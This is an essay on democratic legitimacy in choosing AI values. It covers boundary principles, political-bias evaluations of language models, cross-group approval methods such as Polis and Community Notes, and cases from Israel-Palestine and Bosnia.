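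Steingrüber and Baum's main example is a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. The user must live with a value she doesn't share. They treat this as possible coercion because the assistant gives her no command. Similarly, a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed doesn't order its passenger to slow down. Beckman's version of the principle would cover neither case if nobody claimed a right to regulate the user's conduct.

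A defender of democratic control who relies on coercion has to establish four things, and Steingrüber and Baum have doubts about each.

The argument applies only if developers can coerce users through a model's constraints. Steingrüber and Baum accept that coercion can be indirect. An abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account, and a developer might coerce a user by limiting what she can do with an AI. Whether this happens depends on the user's alternatives. If an assistant won't buy meat but she can easily use another one or buy the meat herself, the developer has coerced her no more than a vegan supermarket would. If everyone has to shop through this one assistant, by law or in practice, she may have no reasonable way to get meat.

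The coercion must also be unjustified. Coercion normally needs a justification, and uncertainty about values seems to remove the obvious one. But if people are uncertain about values, it is unclear why they should be sure coercion is wrong. A defender could reply that people are more certain of some values than others. Developers might also find a justification that doesn't depend on knowing which values are correct. For example, they could weight each moral theory's verdicts by how likely the theory is to be true, then choose the constraints with the best overall score.

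A democratic procedure must then be able to justify the coercion. Any such procedure already contains values, such as equal votes or open discussion, that some people may reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to constrain the AI much. Developers would then have to add rules, which would need their own justification.

Max-min approval avoids that stalemate because it always selects an answer. But the answer may have little support, perhaps only 20% on each side, as in Stray's hypothetical example about Gaza. If developers were coercing people, they couldn't justify it to the other 80% by pointing to the approval rate. They would have to argue that the procedure was fair to those who disliked its result.

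The last condition is that experts can't prevent illegitimate coercion without a democratic procedure. Steingrüber and Baum think experts might be able to, either by justifying their choices under uncertainty or by ensuring that users can always choose among several differently aligned AIs. They favour a mix of expert judgment and public participation, at least for some uses, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

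### One answer in three settings

Suppose a recent immigrant asks an AI whether she can get housing benefit, and it says she can't. How much power that gives someone over her depends on where she receives the answer. The table shows who would have a claim to help choose the values and rules behind such answers.

| Where she asks | If binding rules count | If coercion counts | If effects count |
|---|---|---|---|
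| A chatbot with many rivals | Nobody | Nobody | Users, their families, and people whom users' beliefs lead them to help or harm |
| The only assistant through which residents can deal with offices and banks | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes residents use it | Everyone who depends on the assistant | The same people, plus families and other non-users |
| A model with which the benefits office decides claims | Everyone under the benefit rules | Everyone whom the office can penalise, and probably all claimants | The same people, plus relatives abroad who live on money sent home |

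In the first setting, she can ask another chatbot or call the benefits office. A false answer could cost her money, so the developers owe her accuracy, but they haven't taken charge of her conduct. Beckman's principle might give users a say in the terms of use, where the company claims to regulate what they may do with the product, but it wouldn't give them a say in the chatbot's answers.

The all-affected and all-subjected principles differ most when a chatbot's answers demean a minority and none of its members use the chatbot. The minority would have a strong claim to be counted under the all-affected principle. Under the all-subjected principle it would have no claim and would have to rely on the developers' sense of duty.

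Competing chatbots help users only if they differ. If a dozen chatbots had the same constraints, someone who objected to those constraints would have no alternative, and Steingrüber and Baum warn against systems that are too uniformly aligned. Seeking cross-group approval could add to this uniformity, since Stray and colleagues want one source that everyone trusts. If that source displaced all the alternatives, people who disliked its balanced answers could claim a say that they don't have while competitors exist.

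In the second setting, residents can apply for benefits only through one company's assistant. If it wrongly tells the woman that she doesn't qualify and refuses to file her application, she can't apply. Under this principle, everyone who would have to apply through the assistant has a claim to help decide what it may refuse to do. The strength of the claim doesn't depend on need, so a rich resident who will never apply for benefits has as strong a claim as the woman does. A person abroad who hopes to immigrate has no claim unless they too must go through the assistant.

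This reasoning fits refusals better than opinions. If the same assistant gives a one-sided answer about whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, users can still read a newspaper and vote as they like. Abizadeh's starting point may apply to more than borders, because Raz's idea of independence excludes manipulation as well as coercion. Developers who secretly slanted an assistant's answers to steer its users would subject them to another person's will. But it would be difficult to tell manipulation from a sincere attempt to summarise a dispute.

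The government could also deal with the second setting by opening the market. Once people could switch to another assistant, they would no longer be coerced and would lose their claim to a say. Competition wouldn't help a minority that both assistants demeaned, because the inability to switch didn't cause its problem.

In the third setting, the reply determines whether the woman receives the money. She can't take her claim to a different state, and the office can punish her if she gives false information. The office is applying rules to her, as Beckman's public health department does, whereas the chatbot, like the physics department, gave her a reason to believe something. Everyone under the office's rules should therefore have a say in them, including the model's instructions for handling doubtful cases.

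The woman could have a say in the benefit rules without having a vote on her own application. Valentini points out that it would be absurd to let job applicants help choose who gets the job, even though they have the most at stake. Citizens may already have a say through the legislature that passed the benefit rules. Recent immigrants usually can't vote in its elections, so polling claimants would help people in the woman's position most.

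If the office bought its model from a company, it may be unclear who owes her that say. Andrić describes an imaginary country, Lazyland, that saves effort by giving legal force to whatever traffic laws its neighbour Bureaucracia adopts. When Bureaucracia considers a new speed limit, the Lazylanders object and want a vote. The limit would legally bind them, so the version of the principle based on legal bindingness implies that they should have one. Andrić thinks this result is wrong and counts against the principle, because the Bureaucracians are only governing themselves and the Lazylanders chose to copy them.

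A benefits office that automatically installs every update to a general-purpose model behaves much like Lazyland. Claimants should complain mainly to the office, which could have tested the update or refused it. The company is more responsible if it built the model to decide benefit claims, because it knows its choices will govern people who had no part in making them.

### What neither principle settles

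Valentini rejects subjection as a general test of who should decide, just as she rejects being affected. She would ask instead what a practice is for, which values matter in it, and what arrangement is feasible. A teacher has authority over her pupils, but letting them vote on the content of their exams would defeat the purpose of educating them. A vote also doesn't always make authority legitimate. If your neighbours held a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify the street, and you didn't bother to vote, Valentini doubts that being offered a vote would oblige you to pay.

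She tests both principles against her own experience. In 2016 she was an Italian citizen living in Britain, and she couldn't vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American result would affect her more. She also argues that she was subject to both countries' laws to much the same degree, because each country threatened to punish her if she broke its laws on its territory. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her considerably more.

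Valentini explains this partly by feasibility, since Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while America couldn't have included everyone its election affected. She also thinks Britain may have broken an implicit agreement, because people like her had moved there expecting the protection of European citizenship, and Britain was changing the terms without giving them a vote. She concedes that this is disputable, since member states had always been free to leave the Union. One person's sense of unfairness can't refute a general principle, but her example identifies a reason for inclusion that both principles overlook.

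The same reason could apply to AI. A blind man might arrange his working life around one assistant, and its developers might then decide to remove a feature he needs. He can switch to a rival with some effort, so they haven't coerced him. A would-be immigrant may also have far more at stake in what the assistant tells voters. But the blind man relied on the company's product, and the company could easily consult him before making the change.

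Valentini's approach would also let designers poll opposing political camps to gain their trust, even when nobody has power over their members.

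## Counting the recognised groups of a political community

Designers who want opposing camps to trust an AI usually take the sides from public life, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, rather than first working out whom the AI affects or coerces. They do this partly for convenience, but some democratic theorists also think it makes sense to start from communities that could govern themselves well, which are often the ones that already exist.

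### Why existing communities might be the right units

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists should stop looking for a single principle of inclusion and ask which groups of people could govern themselves well together. Including an affected minority in an electorate doesn't guarantee it influence, because the majority may vote as before or even harden its position against the newcomers. Miller therefore judges a boundary by how the people inside it are likely to make decisions, relying on the values of political equality and solidarity.

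Political equality requires that members have as equal an opportunity as possible to influence decisions. A single vote can't provide this, because the minority normally loses. But if the same people vote on many different matters over the years, each of them can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. Miller takes this as a reason to prefer a stable electorate to the one the all-affected principle seems to require, which would change with every decision.

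This argument fails if the same majority wins every time. Miller therefore wants boundaries to enclose people whose basic interests depend on one another, and he thinks the borders of existing states often do. Where a cultural majority decides every cultural question in its own favour, he sees a democratic case for new boundaries, through a federal system or secession.

Solidarity matters because a democracy can't rely mainly on force. People who feel solidarity obey laws they dislike, expecting others to do the same, and are reluctant to impose policies that would divide the community. Miller expects them to look for solutions that every member can reasonably accept. Cross-group approval has much the same goal, but a developer pursues it with a formula that doesn't require the sides to care about each other.

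The affinity principle gives a more direct reason to start from existing groups. On this view, people should form a demos if they share an identity and want to be governed together. Miller thinks a full theory of boundaries must take shared identity into account, but he places it outside democratic theory. Critics object that the principle makes the boundaries of a democracy depend on historical accident and so favours existing states. Identity could still matter for democratic reasons if people need a common culture before they can develop solidarity. Theorists disagree about whether they do, and some think any group can develop solidarity by cooperating for long enough.

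Both arguments are about who should share a government, so for an AI they apply most directly to the choice of whom to poll. They don't settle how to divide those people into sides, though Miller's worry about permanent majorities suggests a way to do it. Developers can't give a minority its own state, but by counting it as a side under max-min approval, they can let it block an answer. A cultural minority that always loses has a stronger claim to this protection than a party that wins every second election. Affinity would support counting both as sides, as long as the members of each think of themselves as a group. But it doesn't determine how finely to divide people, since one person may be Scottish, British, Catholic and a Labour voter.

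Recognised groups also have practical advantages. People can say which party they support, so designers don't have to infer it. Other researchers can repeat a test with the same groups and compare results across models or years. This would be harder if the sides changed with every question, although the sides might then fit each question better.

### What Democrats and Republicans see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans from both parties to compare anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and assess their partisan slant. They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

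*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Participants found Google's models the least slanted and perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's. They perceived the second-strongest left slant in models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

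The hostile media effect can't easily explain these results, because Democrats saw bias in their own favour.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model made by Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, because execution gives people no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and participants saw it as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states remain divided. Participants found neutral answers like this less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them.

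A two-sided list worked well here, since members of both parties noticed the same fault and a simple instruction reduced it. But a Republican might see no slant in an answer and still think it represents her view badly. Rating every answer on a line between two parties can also hide the fact that a position is missing. Someone who opposes both abortion and the death penalty on religious grounds agrees with many Democrats about executions, but for different reasons. If an answer left those reasons out, participants might still place it midway between the parties.

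Hall also warned that neutral answers might reinforce the status quo. That risk seems greater when the only sides are the two parties that already share power, because neither party will object if an answer ignores a position they both reject.

### Tests in which no partisan takes part

Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly. Anthropic and OpenAI have built cheaper tests in which a language model grades the answers.

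Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help with the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of replies for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

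A model can score well on Anthropic's test by arguing equally hard for whichever side the user asks about. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies, the highest rate of the six models. The test measures whether users on two sides get equally good service. Cross-group approval concerns a single answer that both sides read, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

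OpenAI instead varied the wording of its questions. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. GPT-5 thinking graded the replies from 0 to 1 for five forms of bias, such as one-sided coverage and stating political opinions as the model's own. The worst-case scores of two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

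OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. It says this is partly because politically slanted questions are rare, so the figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

The five versions of each topic all lie on one line between liberal and conservative, so they don't count as five sides. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests along a single axis are insufficient. It also found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and identified far-left content with 19.2% accuracy and far-right content with 2.0%. Models that classify articles this badly may also misjudge which answers each side would find fair.

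Anthropic compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with others. It agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they both miss the same things. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise, and only members of that side can confirm that they recognise the description.

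Both companies focused on American politics. OpenAI reports early signs that the same forms of bias appear in other regions, which may well be true. But liberals and conservatives wouldn't be the obvious sides in a country with six large parties, or in a dispute between two language communities.

Both companies have since replaced the models they tested in 2025, but they still test for political bias. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the same evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

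### A model's idea of the average partisan

Researchers have also asked a model to predict what each party would like. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 social media users who installed a browser extension that could change the posts they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned each user to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

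One of the algorithms, called Diverse Approval, treated the two parties as sides. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored posts from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican would find them, and did the same for the average Democrat. Posts that scored at least 3 for both could replace the political and social posts in a user's feed, and the algorithm favoured those whose lower score was high. This is close to max-min approval with two sides, except that the scores were a model's estimates rather than ratings from actual Republicans and Democrats.

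Across all five algorithms combined, hostility between the parties fell slightly. The gap between how warmly participants felt about their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The 1,433 people assigned to Diverse Approval moved in the same direction, but too little to rule out chance. Two other algorithms each had a statistically significant effect without using a model to predict what a partisan would like. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from credible outlets of varied political leanings.

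This is weak evidence against using parties as sides. The differences between the algorithms may be due to chance, and the researchers measured feelings about the parties, not approval of the posts. They also didn't systematically validate GPT-4o-mini's scores, so the posts it chose may not have appealed to real Republicans and Democrats. Hall had warned in 2025 that AI couldn't yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

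Stray and colleagues cite research showing that people think supporters of the other party are more extreme and more alike than they really are. A model trained on what people write may have learned the same misperception.

### Why a dialogue between Israelis and Palestinians had three sides

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a project in which real members of each side voted. They ran it from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part.

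The organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three separate sides. They decided against the more obvious division into Israelis and Palestinians because Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either, and a two-sided process could have marginalised them. The organisers would have had to classify these citizens by either citizenship or nationality, and in both cases a larger group's average could have hidden their objections.

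Each side first held its own dialogue, to find out what its members agreed on and to build trust. The first group had to begin without reassuring results from the others, and the organisers gave Israeli Jews that position because of the imbalance of power. The participants named red lines, meaning acts they wouldn't commit or wouldn't accept from the other side. One of the Israeli Jews' red lines was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some feared that this red line would stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. The group agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not.

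About 120 people joined the final dialogue, which they could follow in Hebrew, Arabic or English. It had four steps:

1. Participants answered questions anonymously in their own words and voted on one another's statements. Nobody could vote on every statement, so an algorithm estimated the missing votes.
2. The organisers selected statements whose lowest approval rate across groups was high. A wrong estimate for one small subgroup could have eliminated a good statement, so they also included statements that did well under the method behind Community Notes.
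3. A language model condensed the selected statements into a short list, and native speakers checked the wording.
4. Participants voted on every statement on the list, and the organisers counted these votes without any AI estimates.

The organisers expected unequal numbers from the three sides and didn't want to turn anyone away to even them out, so they gave each side equal weight in the count. They reported each statement's lowest approval rate among the three sides. They also asked participants to rank the statements, scored each statement separately within each side, and averaged the three scores. A side with 20 people would therefore count for as much as a side with 60.

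A small side's approval rate is less reliable than a large side's. The organisers published no figures for individual sides because they feared that someone might use them to sow division, so readers can't tell how precise the lowest rates are.

Slanted questions could have disadvantaged a side even with equal weight in the final vote, so representatives of each side reviewed the wording of all messages and questions, the condensed statements before the vote, and the results afterwards. The technical team was based largely in the United States and Britain but also included Israelis and Palestinians. Reviews by each side are easier to arrange with recognised groups, because their members know they belong to them and can choose people to speak for them, whereas a cluster that an algorithm finds in survey data has no representatives.

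The participants agreed on ten statements, five of them demands to world leaders and five messages to people living in the region. Each demand had at least 90% agreement on every side, and the highest-ranked was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the least support of the ten, but at least 84% of the participants on every side agreed with it. A statement recognising both peoples' right to self-determination reached at least 96%.

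All the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, which probably explains much of this agreement. Konya and colleagues warn that the results don't represent the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. Listing the right groups couldn't solve this, because it didn't bring in the many members of each group who see no partner for peace on the other side. The project did show that people from all three groups could agree on more than platitudes during a war, though many had expected a joint dialogue to fail.

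### People who belong to none of the groups

The third side gave Palestinian citizens of Israel their own group, but a Palestinian refugee living in Lebanon still belonged to none. The main objection to fixed groups is that they leave some people out. The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina has this problem.

The constitution comes from the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, which ended a war among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. It names these three groups as "constituent peoples" and reserves offices for them. Voters in one part of the country, the Federation, elect a Bosniak and a Croat to the three-member presidency, and voters in the other part, Republika Srpska, elect a Serb. The House of Peoples, a chamber of parliament that must approve every law, has five members from each people. The constitution calls everyone else "Others", and they can't hold any of these posts.

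Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged these rules at the European Court of Human Rights. Bosnia's election commission had confirmed in writing that Finci couldn't stand for election because of his Jewish origin. In December 2009, in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the Court ruled that the rules discriminated against both men. The judges accepted that peace in 1995 had required the approval of the three peoples, and that this could explain why other communities weren't represented at the negotiations. But they found no reasonable justification for continuing to exclude everyone else. They didn't require Bosnia to give up power-sharing altogether, since it could share power without automatically excluding other communities.

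People whom the rules excluded in other ways brought later cases.

| Case | Who complained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zornić* (2014) | A woman who described herself only as a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina and declined to declare an ethnic group | Discrimination |
| *Pilav* (2016) | A Bosniak in Republika Srpska, who couldn't stand for the presidency while living there | Discrimination |
| *Pudarić* (2020) | A Serb in the Federation, who couldn't stand for the presidency while living there | Discrimination |
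| *Kovačević* (2023 and 2025) | A voter in Sarajevo who couldn't vote for the candidates he preferred because of the ethnic and territorial rules | Discrimination in 2023, but the Court's Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible in 2025 |

The 2025 decision concerned a voter's complaint and left the earlier judgments about candidates in place. Bosnia still hadn't changed the rules by then, more than fifteen years after the first judgment. An amendment needs the support of politicians from the three peoples, and those politicians have little reason to give up their guaranteed posts. Northern Ireland's assembly, which gives unionists and nationalists a special role in some votes, faces similar complaints from people who are neither.

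A survey that lists only Democrats and Republicans can fail people in much the same ways. A Green Party supporter belongs to a group that isn't on the list, as Sejdić and Finci did. Someone who rejects party labels is in Zornić's position. Assigning her to whichever party she leans towards would be hard to defend under the affinity principle, which depends on people wanting to belong together. Pilav and Pudarić belonged to listed peoples but didn't live where the rules required. A Republican who supports abortion rights has a similar problem, because her party's average may be a poor guide to her views.

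Leaving someone off a survey's list is a smaller wrong than barring them from office because of their ethnicity. The designers may still poll them and publish the results. But if only the listed sides' approval rates determine the winning answer, the ratings of people outside those sides don't affect it.

Designers could add a side for everyone else, but its members might share nothing except being left out of the other sides, so its average could hide sharp disagreements. Designers could also keep the recognised sides and show each winning answer to people outside them before using it. If most Roma respondents rejected an answer that the recognised sides liked, the designers would have a reason to consider making the Roma a side.

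## Finding the sides in what people say they believe

A Republican who supports abortion rights fits badly into a survey that sorts people by party. Designers could instead ask her what she thinks about abortion and group her with people who gave similar answers. On the death penalty, she might end up with different people. Sides formed this way are specific to an issue, so nobody has to be a Democrat or a Bosniak to count. The method also works in countries whose parties the designers know little about, and it may reveal sides that nobody expected. The legalists in the Gaza example don't appear on any list of parties, but they would stand out in a survey that asked who should decide whether a war is a genocide.

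To sort people into sides by their opinions, designers have to choose which questions to ask, how similar two people's answers must be to put them on the same side, and how many sides to look for.

### One survey question for each issue

Stray and colleagues used the simplest method. For each of 20 contested issues in American politics, they searched past surveys for one question that captured the main disagreement, and divided people into two sides by their answers. On abortion, one side wanted it legal in all or most cases, and the other wanted it illegal in all or most cases.

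To give the sides something to rate, the researchers took ten questions on each issue from Reddit, some neutral and some strongly slanted, and generated eight replies to each. Five were the ordinary replies of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a "balanced" reply with a short paragraph for each side. Each of the 7,434 US participants rated four replies on four different issues without knowing which model had written them. The researchers named the dataset PARETO.

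On every issue, at least one reply averaged above 0.60 with both sides. Participants said how far they agreed that they approved of a reply, and the researchers scored strong disagreement as 0, the midpoint as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. An average of 0.60 therefore means mild approval, less than halfway from the midpoint to "agree", rather than approval by 60% of each side. The best replies on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70 with both sides, while abortion and healthcare were harder.

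The table shows average scores over all 20 issues for the replies that GPT 5.4 wrote.

| Reply | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Arguing the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced reply | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, approval fell surprisingly little when people read a balanced reply instead of one that argued their own case. On 12 of the 20 issues, the balanced reply also came closest to maximum equal approval. When the researchers asked participants whether a reply was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, the balanced reply scored at most 2% lower. But some drops in approval were much larger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the reply included the other side. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school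 vouchers, rejecting the exercise altogether.

The ordinary replies of every model except xAI's Grok leaned liberal on average. Newer models have since appeared, so this result may be out of date. The finding that opposed groups can like the same text should hold for longer because it depends less on which model wrote the text.

PARETO also supports the decision to sort people issue by issue. It analysed participants' positions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which answers vary most. The first direction ran from liberal to conservative, as expected. But opinions about labour unions and the death penalty ran almost at right angles to it, and many participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. A survey that balanced liberals against conservatives on the death penalty would therefore have had many supporters and opponents of executions on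 both sides, and their objections to an answer could have disappeared into each side's average.

The researchers can't use this data to test their assumption that every issue has two sides. Participants answered only one question about each issue, which isn't enough to detect a third position. Someone who would allow abortion only in the first three months might be counted on the same side as someone who would always allow it. To find out whether they belong together, researchers would have to ask several questions about abortion and look for patterns in the answers.

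### How Polis groups voters

Polis looks for such patterns in votes. Taiwan used it to consult the public about rules for Uber, and organisations elsewhere have used it on many other questions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, and *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describe how it works:

1. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's.
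2. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fills in the missing votes.
3. Principal component analysis reduces the table to a flat map, on which people who voted alike are close together.
4. A method called k-means clustering divides the map into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis allows at most five groups, and fewer when it has little to sort.
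5. The software estimates how many members of each group agree with a statement, and multiplies the groups' rates together.

The final score for a statement $c$ is

$$\prod_{g} \frac{A_g(c)+1}{N_g(c)+2}$$

where $N_g(c)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement and $A_g(c)$ is the number who agreed. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the organisation behind Polis, explains the added numbers. They set a group's rate at one half until somebody votes, so a single "agree" raises it only to two-thirds, not to 100%.

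Multiplying the groups' approval rates usually gives results close to max-min approval, because a low rate in one group lowers the whole product. But the product also depends on how many groups the software finds. In this invented example, group B splits into two halves that vote identically.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Product with two groups | Product after B splits | Lowest rate |
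|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Q | 65% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 65% |

P wins with two groups and Q wins with three, even though no votes have changed, because splitting B makes its opinion count twice. Max-min approval selects Q both times, so it is safer when the number of groups is uncertain. Splitting a group into halves that voted differently could still change its result.

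The number of groups is often uncertain. *It Takes Three to Converse* recalculated the groupings and found the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations. Some of the mismatch may come from late votes, which Polis's figures included. Even so, a designer would want to know that the number of sides was stable before letting it determine an AI's answers. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says that no single method of finding groups is the right one, and that people could define groups by responses to a few hand-picked statements, which is nearly what Stray and colleagues did.

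K-means can also split people who aren't really divided. If opinions were spread evenly across the map, Polis would still draw a boundary and report at least two groups. People close to the boundary on either side would agree with each other more than with most of their own group.

Even with the right groups, the winning statement may have almost no support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans who agree with one another and 100 Democrats who agree with one another, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a couple of opinions. Those opinions have 1% support in each party. Every other opinion has no support in one of the parties, so a rule that ranks statements by their support in the party where they have the least will select one that 198 of the 200 people don't hold. Designers could avoid this by requiring a minimum level of support and reporting no common ground if no statement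 reaches it.

Another worry is that statements might win because they are too vague for anyone to reject. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measured vagueness by how much readers disagreed about what a statement would allow in particular cases. They applied the measure to four public Polis datasets, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, each with two main groups. Vaguer statements didn't win more support from the less favourable group. This is reassuring but tentative, because a language model simulated the readers, and in a separate test its results matched those of human readers only moderately well.

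### Positions on a line

Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts, doesn't sort raters into groups at all. It gives every rater and every note a position on a line, which it works out from the ratings. The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give to note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is higher for raters who tend to be generous. The positions of the rater and the note are $f_u$ and $f_n$, and their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for viewpoints, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

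Nobody labels the raters as left or right. The software starts with random positions and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It also penalises large numbers, to keep a few ratings from producing extreme values. The settings given in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) penalise $i_n$ five times as heavily as the positions. The model therefore attributes a high rating to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remainder to the note itself.

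For example, suppose that right-wing raters, at $+1$, outnumber left-wing raters, at $-1$, by four to one. Assume that $\mu$ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and there is no penalty. If every right-wing rater marks a note helpful and every left-wing rater marks it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.8. The model fits these ratings exactly with $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.5$, since $0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1$ for the right and $0.4 + 0.1 - 0.5 = 0$ for the left.

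A second note also averages 0.8, but 80% of each camp marked it helpful. The model gives it $i_n = 0.4$ and $f_n = 0$. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives X's original threshold for $i_n$ as 0.40. X would therefore have published the second note and not the first, even though their averages are the same.

This method doesn't require designers to decide how many groups there are or where each one ends, but they still have to choose how many lines to use. X uses one line to avoid finding patterns in noise, and says it expects to add more as its data grow.

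### A second line of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the basic model to about 213 million public ratings of 2.3 million notes, giving each rater and note a position on two lines. Adding numbers to a model always improves its fit to data it has already seen, so they also hid some ratings and checked how well the model predicted them. On a later, smaller release of the data, a second line reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, on the scale from 0 to 1. A third line reduced it further by less than 0.001.

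They repeated the exercise after shuffling the ratings at random. The second line still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions, but it didn't improve the predictions. Anyone who infers sides from opinion data should run a similar check, because an algorithm can find convincing sides where none exist. Revel and Pénigaud suspect that the Community Notes model has a related flaw and pushes raters towards two opposed camps even if the ratings contain none.

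Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second line merely reflected what the notes were about. They learned raters' positions from eight topics and used them to predict ratings on two others, COVID and Ukraine. On both, the second line improved the predictions more than the first, so this disagreement between raters seems to persist across topics.

It is less clear what the disagreement is about. The first line looks like left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They did not measure trust directly, and they acknowledge that differences between regions or languages may explain part of the pattern.

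Where a note lies on the second line is closely related to whether X publishes it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth that divided raters least on the first line and sorted them into five equal groups by their distance from the middle of the second. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the middle, but only 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it.

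X's current rule would reject the notes in the second group, on which left and right agree, even if its model had a second line, because their helpfulness scores were low with either one line or two. Some may just be worse notes. With one line, they look like mildly unhelpful notes that nobody feels strongly about, but the second line shows that people at one end of it like them. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should use this information. Requiring agreement across both lines would make the rule stricter, while accepting agreement across either would make it looser.

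The same problem can arise with AI answers. Suppose a reply about vaccine safety relies on official statistics, and half of the left and half of the right trust the agencies that publish them. Of the people who trust the agencies, 90% approve of the reply, compared with 20% of those who don't. If the sides are left and right, each approves at 55%, and the reply looks acceptable and balanced. If each is divided again by trust, making four sides, the lowest approval rate is 20%.

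Designers who wanted those four sides would have to decide where trust ends and distrust begins. Andreou and Sirivianos found that active raters formed two separate clusters from left to right, but were spread continuously from trust to distrust. No gap separates the trusting from the distrustful, and moving the boundary would change each side's approval rate. Left and right are easier to treat as sides because fewer people are in between.

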